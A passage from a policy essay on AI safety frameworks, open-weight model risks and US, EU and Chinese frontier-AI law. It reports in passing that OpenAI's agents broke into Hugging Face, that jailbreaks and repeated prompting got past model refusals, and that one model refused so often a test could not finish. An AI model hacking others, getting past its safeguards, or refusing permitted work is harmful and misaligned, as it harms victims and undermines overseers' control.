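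| Moonshot | None in either collection | Model card for Kimi K3 | British and American government institutes, after the online launch but before the planned release of the weights |
| DeepSeek | None in either collection | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba | None in either collection | Unclear | Unclear |
| Xiaomi | None in either collection | Unclear | Unclear |
| Mistral | None in either collection | Unclear | Unclear |

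An answer of "unclear" means a developer may or may not have followed the practice. METR's study covered models from early 2026, so it can't show that outsiders tested any American company's newest model before release.

### Missing documents and missing practices

A company can follow safety practices without disclosing them. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication but kept the results private (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Mistral may have a safety framework that the public has not seen, because it has signed the European Union's code of practice, which asks developers of the most capable models to write one for regulators.

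Z.ai has acted cautiously at least once without a published framework. In August 2026 it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had trained the model to find such flaws, but wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that this ability "developed faster than we expected". The delay resembles an if-then commitment, but Z.ai had never published the condition that would trigger it, so outsiders had no threshold against which to judge whether two weeks was long enough. Customers could also use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's own service during the delay, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking abilities.

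In other cases the practice seems to be missing too. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, the previous model, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. Zhang and colleagues also cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk tests.

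### The Chinese route

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under China's AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed body. They promised to assess safety before release, keep testing afterwards and deal with vulnerabilities promptly. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the promises that Zhang and colleagues quote do not set capability thresholds or require a company to withhold a model.

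A new version in July 2025 added the risk of misuse "in frontier fields". According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, five more companies signed it, but DeepSeek did not take part.

The same month, Concordia AI and the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework that looks much more like the American ones. It has "yellow lines", which call for stronger protection and oversight, and "red lines", which can trigger restrictions on a model's development or release. It covers hacking, biological threats and loss of control. A follow-up report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), adds tests of whether agents change for the worse as they expand their own memory and tools. The framework is meant as an example for developers to adopt, and it doesn't bind those that haven't adopted it.

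The Chinese state also has rules, but they mostly address other dangers. Since August 2023, companies have had to register public-facing models that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before release. An April 2025 standard lists 31 risks to test for, in areas such as political content, discrimination and reliability. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework mentions weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and its second version gives much more attention to open-source models (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but the framework is only guidance. An October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law mentions AI risks but creates no new binding duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

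Zhang and colleagues propose building on the registration system. To register a model, a developer would need a safety framework with several thresholds above the model's current abilities and planned safeguards for each. The model would also have to pass tests for catastrophic risk, perhaps those the Shanghai laboratory has already developed. This could reach developers that feel no pressure from their rivals. However, the system was designed for services offered to the public, so regulators would have to extend it explicitly to cover publishing weights.

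### How practices travel between the two countries

Both American and Chinese developers signed the Seoul commitments. Eight signatories published no framework, including all three Chinese ones. The other five were from other countries, so being Chinese can't fully explain why a signatory didn't publish one.

Test methods have spread more readily than pledges. The Shanghai framework recommends WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two biology tests from American-led teams. Researchers can use a published test without needing their employer's permission to join anything. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai laboratory, also chairs a group whose vice-chairs come from state security and testing bodies. At the group's first meeting, he suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise one another's test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

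Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Regulators are therefore probably better placed than rival developers to change these labs' safety practices.

Chinese testing also puts little pressure on developers to compete on safety, because customers often can't tell which models are dangerous. In 2025 CAICT, a government-affiliated institute, tested fifteen models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai and rated two of them high-risk. But it anonymised most of its results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

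Z.ai may have been imitating American developers with its two-week delay, since they had already restricted models with strong hacking abilities. But Z.ai had other reasons to be careful. Its own model had surprised it, and Axios reported that the Trump administration seemed to be considering rules for open-source models.

### Why an open-weight release is final

A developer that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its filters and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently gives up all of these options, as the UK AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily. The institute didn't need to reverse it in DeepSeek V4-Pro, because the model occasionally refused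 hacking tasks but complied after a few repeat attempts.

Closed models have weaknesses too. According to The Next Web, researchers at Far.ai, a nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. But Google and xAI can fix their models for every user at once.

Safety practices therefore have to spread to an open-weight developer before it publishes a dangerous model. If Z.ai adopted the industry's strictest framework next year, it could apply that framework to its next model, but anyone could still use GLM-5.3 without the framework's protections.

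### How long the leaders' safeguards delay access

Safeguards that only the leading closed developers use are still useful for a while, because open models lag behind. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the average lag in general capability since January 2026 at four months in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). For hacking, UK AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, based on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. A newer estimate, based on GLM-5.3 and listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is six to seven months.

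Even if a closed developer's filters block every attempt to misuse a dangerous ability in its model, that ability becomes widely available once someone releases an open-weight model that also has it.

| Estimate | Lag | Wide access begins | Share of the first two years with the ability contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | 4 months | 1 May | 17% |
| UK AISI, hacking | 4 to 7 months | 1 May to 1 August | 17 to 29% |
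| Epoch AI, hacking | 6 to 7 months | 1 July to 1 August | 25 to 29% |

These dates depend on several assumptions:

- The filters never fail and nobody steals the closed model.
- The open developer publishes its weights as soon as its model catches up, without any lasting safeguard.
- Models with equal test scores are equally dangerous.
- Future lags will be like past ones.

If the first assumption is wrong, the real delay is shorter. The third assumption may make the delay look shorter than it is. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. An open model can also lack the most dangerous skill even if it does well on average. The British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, report in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that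 Kimi K3 did not manage to run code of its choice on a target in any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in an average of 20 of them.

The estimates also show different trends. UK AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell from the six to ten months it found for most of 2025, while Epoch's estimate for general capability rose from about three months to four. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 similar to a six-month-old model overall and a four-month-old one in hacking, the reverse of Epoch's pattern. UK AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities, so they can't be used to estimate the lag for biological weapons.

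A closed developer can't extend the delay just by releasing its model later. In the example, if it waited until 1 March, an open model would still arrive on 1 May, unless open developers learn from using the closed model.

Persuading one open developer to withhold a model may not help for long. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3, which did better on the institutes' hacking tests, by 27 July. Had Z.ai withheld GLM-5.2, a stronger open model would still have appeared within 41 days if Moonshot had kept to its schedule. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable open-weight models, and a lasting delay would require all of those near the frontier to withhold theirs.

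### The reasons for holding out

Few holdouts have publicly explained why they haven't adopted the practices. Z.ai, for instance, didn't answer TechCrunch's questions about GLM-5.2. Much of the defense of these developers comes from supporters of open models and people who know the Chinese industry.

One explanation is limited computing power. Several people told Asia Society that American restrictions leave Chinese labs with less of it for safety tests. This is plausible for large studies, but some useful tests are cheap to run. UK AISI estimates that one attempt at its simulated attack on a company network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Experts have to design such a test first, but developers could share one. Writing a framework takes staff time but hardly any computing power.

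Supporters of openness argue that open models help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents after American models' safeguards had blocked its requests. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replies that hospitals, unlike criminals, can't change tactics in a week.

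Even if Delangue is right, a developer can still test a model before publishing it and set a threshold above which it would keep the weights private. OpenAI and Google have both released open-weight models while having safety frameworks, although they kept their most capable models closed. Openness also doesn't justify skipping safety practices for closed models. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an online service, where Alibaba could run the same kind of filters as Anthropic.

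Some Chinese experts doubt that the most serious risks are near. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. But the same think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Kimi K3's failures give some reason to doubt how dangerous open models are today, but Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each.

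Holdouts may also distrust rules that the leaders helped to write, with some reason. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's main complaint about open-weight models shifted from the theft of its intellectual property to safety. Weeks after OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI's president warned about open models with strong hacking abilities and linked to GLM-5.3's launch page.

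Developers could reasonably object to a law that would let the leaders decide who may release a model. That objection is a poor reason not to publish a framework, because the Seoul commitments let each company choose its own thresholds, and Chinese developers could start from the Shanghai framework instead of an American one.

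## Turning voluntary practice into law

A law can require a developer to write a safety framework even if rivals, customers and employees have not persuaded it to. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 now do so or soon will. The state laws require a framework only from companies with large revenues, so they may miss some of the open-weight developers that have no framework.

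The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with weapons or loss of control, whether or not they sign the European code. A company that signs the code's safety chapter can show that it complies with the Act by writing a framework, following it and reporting on each model to the EU's AI Office. A company that doesn't sign has to show this in some other way.

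The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The governor called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, New York rewrote its own act to resemble California's, and Illinois borrowed from both.

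| | EU code, safety chapter | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those with models that pose systemic risk, which the EU presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Those with models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| Framework | Goes to the regulator; a public summary where necessary | Public | Public | Public |
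| Must the company follow its framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report on each new model | Goes to the regulator | Public | Public | Public |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | Outside tests of models, with exceptions | None required | None required | Yearly audit |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Separate maximum for repeat violations |
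| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits a year later |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws are so similar that they amount to a national standard, since developers offer their models in all three states. Where the laws differ, developers tend to follow the strictest. The newsletter writer lockestep1776 points out in *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine* that a company covered by both California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and New York's 72-hour deadline will work to the shorter one. New York's law has therefore sped up reporting by companies based in California.

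### Duties to disclose and duties to be safe

Most of these duties are about disclosure. A company can meet them by describing a serious risk accurately, even if it does little about that risk.

The duty to follow a framework governs a company's conduct, but the company writes the standard. A company that promises in its framework to pause at some threshold could break the law by not pausing, but if it promises only to "consider" pausing, it takes on little legal obligation.

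Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits. Neither California nor New York requires them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. This matters because most developers' frameworks lacked a regular outside check in 2025. But if a company's framework is weak, an audit against it may show only that the company followed it.

The EU comes closest to requiring a level of safety. The code's signatories may proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They choose the criteria but must defend them to the AI Office. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, a power California does not have under SB 53.

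Its fines are also too small to replace one. In the earlier example of a company worth $1 trillion, a six-week delay cost investors about $11 billion, which is 11,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation. A European fine of 3 percent of yearly turnover would be $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. That is less than the cost of the delay, but large enough for a board to notice. SB 53 probably works mainly through publicity and the risk of a public lawsuit.

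### Why disclosure became law first

These laws fit Karnofsky's observation that lawmakers are more willing to require what developers already do, such as having a framework, than to require ambitious safeguards or pauses. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he adds that policymakers care a great deal about whether developers can adopt a practice without slowing the industry.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic concluded after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which does not include the ban on releasing such models.

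The original RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, included a similar ban on unreasonably risky releases. Before signing it, the governor negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

Illinois's audit requirement is a partial exception. Anthropic and G42 had promised yearly outside reviews of their compliance, but most developers had not. Illinois required audits of every large developer without waiting for them to become an industry norm, though it had a few companies' examples to show that audits were feasible.

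Karnofsky therefore wants companies to adopt more safety practices that don't slow them down, so that lawmakers can require those practices. This could steadily raise the legal minimum, but it wouldn't lead to a mandatory delay, since any delay would slow companies down.

### Whether legal duties prevent loosening

SB 53 still allows a company to weaken its framework. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version within 30 days and explain the change.

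For example, Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite dropped the company's promise to pause less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The law did not prevent this, partly because of the separate compliance framework that Calvin criticised. Mowshowitz cites that framework as evidence that a company will file one document for the law and keep another "for real".

SB 53 should make it much harder for a large developer to abandon frameworks altogether, but it may also discourage ambitious promises. A company can be fined for breaking a promise but not for leaving it out, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the framework modest.

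In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for a model with "High" hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Before 2026, releasing a model without the required safeguards would have broken only the company's own promise, but it could now break the law. A clearer framework would have settled whether OpenAI had done so.

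Legislatures can loosen their own rules too. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, mainly to prevent discrimination, and postponed it twice. xAI sued to block it in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case. In May, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026), so the original law never took effect.

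### Which companies supported the laws

| Measure | Signed or supported | Declined or sought changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral | Meta refused; xAI signed only the safety chapter |
| SB 53 | Anthropic | OpenAI wanted California to accept compliance with federal or European rules |
| RAISE Act | Anthropic, and OpenAI once the governor had signed it | Trade groups opposed the original bill |
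| SB 315 | Anthropic | |

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* confirms Anthropic's support for all three state laws. OpenAI welcomed the RAISE Act, but its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the act's sponsor.

Until June 2026, Anthropic mostly asked for transparency, arguing that the risks were too unclear for precise rules. That month, after its experience with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, it called for mandatory outside testing and a federal agency with the power to block dangerous models. It compared this to how aviation regulators inspect aircraft.

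### The federal government against the states

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from writing their own AI laws. The legal term is preemption, meaning federal law overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funding.

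Political pressure has stopped at least one state bill. Utah's HB 286, written by a Republican, would have required large developers to publish safety plans. In February 2026, the White House told the state senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then failed in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Congress has considered adopting federal AI rules in exchange for preempting state laws. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would have required audits every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. In exchange, it would have frozen for three years state laws on how companies build AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Two technology trade groups supported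 the draft, while consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, a federation of labour unions, criticised the freeze, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

The safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would have barred states from imposing new requirements for risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan proposed that the bill override only state laws that protect people less than it does. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes.

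### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had meanwhile circulated its own bill, which Politico revealed on 16 October. The bill would let a federal judge suspend a model at the Commerce Department's request, but only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. No other agency could halt a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

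Anthropic's draft takes its numbers from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the disasters that a company must plan for. The draft uses them to limit when the government may act, and Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that a model likely to kill only a few people would fall below the threshold. The word "imminent" may be an even greater obstacle, because a regulator might not be able to show that a disaster is close until it is too late to prevent it.

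The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity* makes a serious case for limiting the government's power, arguing that a clear threshold and a judge would stop a president from shutting down models made by companies he dislikes. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, since the government had forced it to suspend Claude Fable 5 in June.

The draft's treatment of the states is harder to defend. It would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. These rules are the core of the state laws Anthropic had supported. In June the company had said states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, called the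 draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He promised to revise it to make clear that states would keep an important role, including in setting standards for evaluators (reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

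### Amodei's five principles

Six weeks later, in his essay of 30 November, Amodei asked for much more. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) describe his five principles for a federal law:

- Developers would assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, not just before release, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
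- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models and audit companies, and the government could block a model's training, internal use or release.
- Embedded evaluators would work inside each company, as bank supervisors work inside banks.
- After training a much more powerful model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. A regulator could extend the wait.
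- The law would slow the most advanced development, either by limiting the computing power that companies spend on new capabilities or by forbidding them to pass certain thresholds without adequate safeguards.

Amodei prefers thresholds to a limit on computing power, and wants a regulator to set them. This would put the if-then commitment into law. Anthropic had dropped its own promise of this kind in February because rivals might not stop. A law would remove that objection for every company it covered.

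He also changed Anthropic's position on state laws. Lotz quotes him as writing that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Trahan had proposed something close to this eleven days earlier. The election had made it much less likely that a bill overriding stronger state laws would pass, so Anthropic gave up less by this change than it would have in October.

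Amodei argues that only a law can secure widespread compliance. This is a significant concession from the leading advocate of the race to the top, although he had never called voluntary action a substitute for regulation. His argument is strongest for delays, which hurt a company more when its rivals keep working, and weaker for publishing a framework, which twelve companies did without any American law requiring it.

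OpenAI's proposal from the same day resembles the fifth principle, since developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before passing each threshold. But UA.News notes that OpenAI did not explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. OpenAI's plan, without an enforcer, would need every rival to agree and keep its word, while Amodei's would need Congress to pass a law and a regulator able to judge the safeguards.

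### Who benefits from the rules

Critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, made this charge in 2025. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) raises the same concern as Le Pogam, that compliance costs would favour the leaders over newcomers. Hot Air adds that the outside evaluators would have financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

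The laws partly address this. A start-up with less than $500 million in revenue doesn't have to publish a framework under SB 53, so the cost falls mainly on the leading companies. Anthropic's June proposal also exempted most small companies, though it would have covered any that trained a sufficiently large model and spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The concern about evaluators is more serious, especially if companies choose and pay them. Government testing, which Amodei's second principle allows, would reduce that problem.

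Another reply, which UA.News attributes to the economist Alex Tabarrok, is that capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas the debate over AI rules is public and voters distrust the industry. Anthropic's draft bill complicates this argument, because the company showed it privately to a few congressional offices and the public saw it only after a leak. But the leak led to criticism within days and a promise to revise the bill, which suggests that public attention does limit what a company can get.

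A law that copies the leaders' practices will be easier for them to follow than for their rivals. A race to the top is supposed to end this way, so the leaders' advantage doesn't by itself prove capture. A more revealing test is whether a rule would make its sponsor do anything new. SB 53 required little of Anthropic, which had published a framework two years earlier. The November principles would require much more, including a wait several times longer than the 14 days Anthropic has adopted voluntarily.

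### The votes in Congress

Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House in January. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join them. Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. That would require 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives if every Democrat voted in favour.

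Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry and prefers self-policing, as in the voluntary accord he signed with six companies. Lawmakers had not agreed by early December on which ideas to include in a bill or whether to override state laws, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

Wiblin thinks that incident reporting, whistleblower protections and "kill switches" might attract enough support from both parties to survive a veto. He also suggests attaching AI provisions to bills that Congress has to pass. The first two measures already exist in state law, and neither would delay a model. A mandatory wait or a power to block training would be much harder to pass, because it would slow the companies that Trump wants to speed up.
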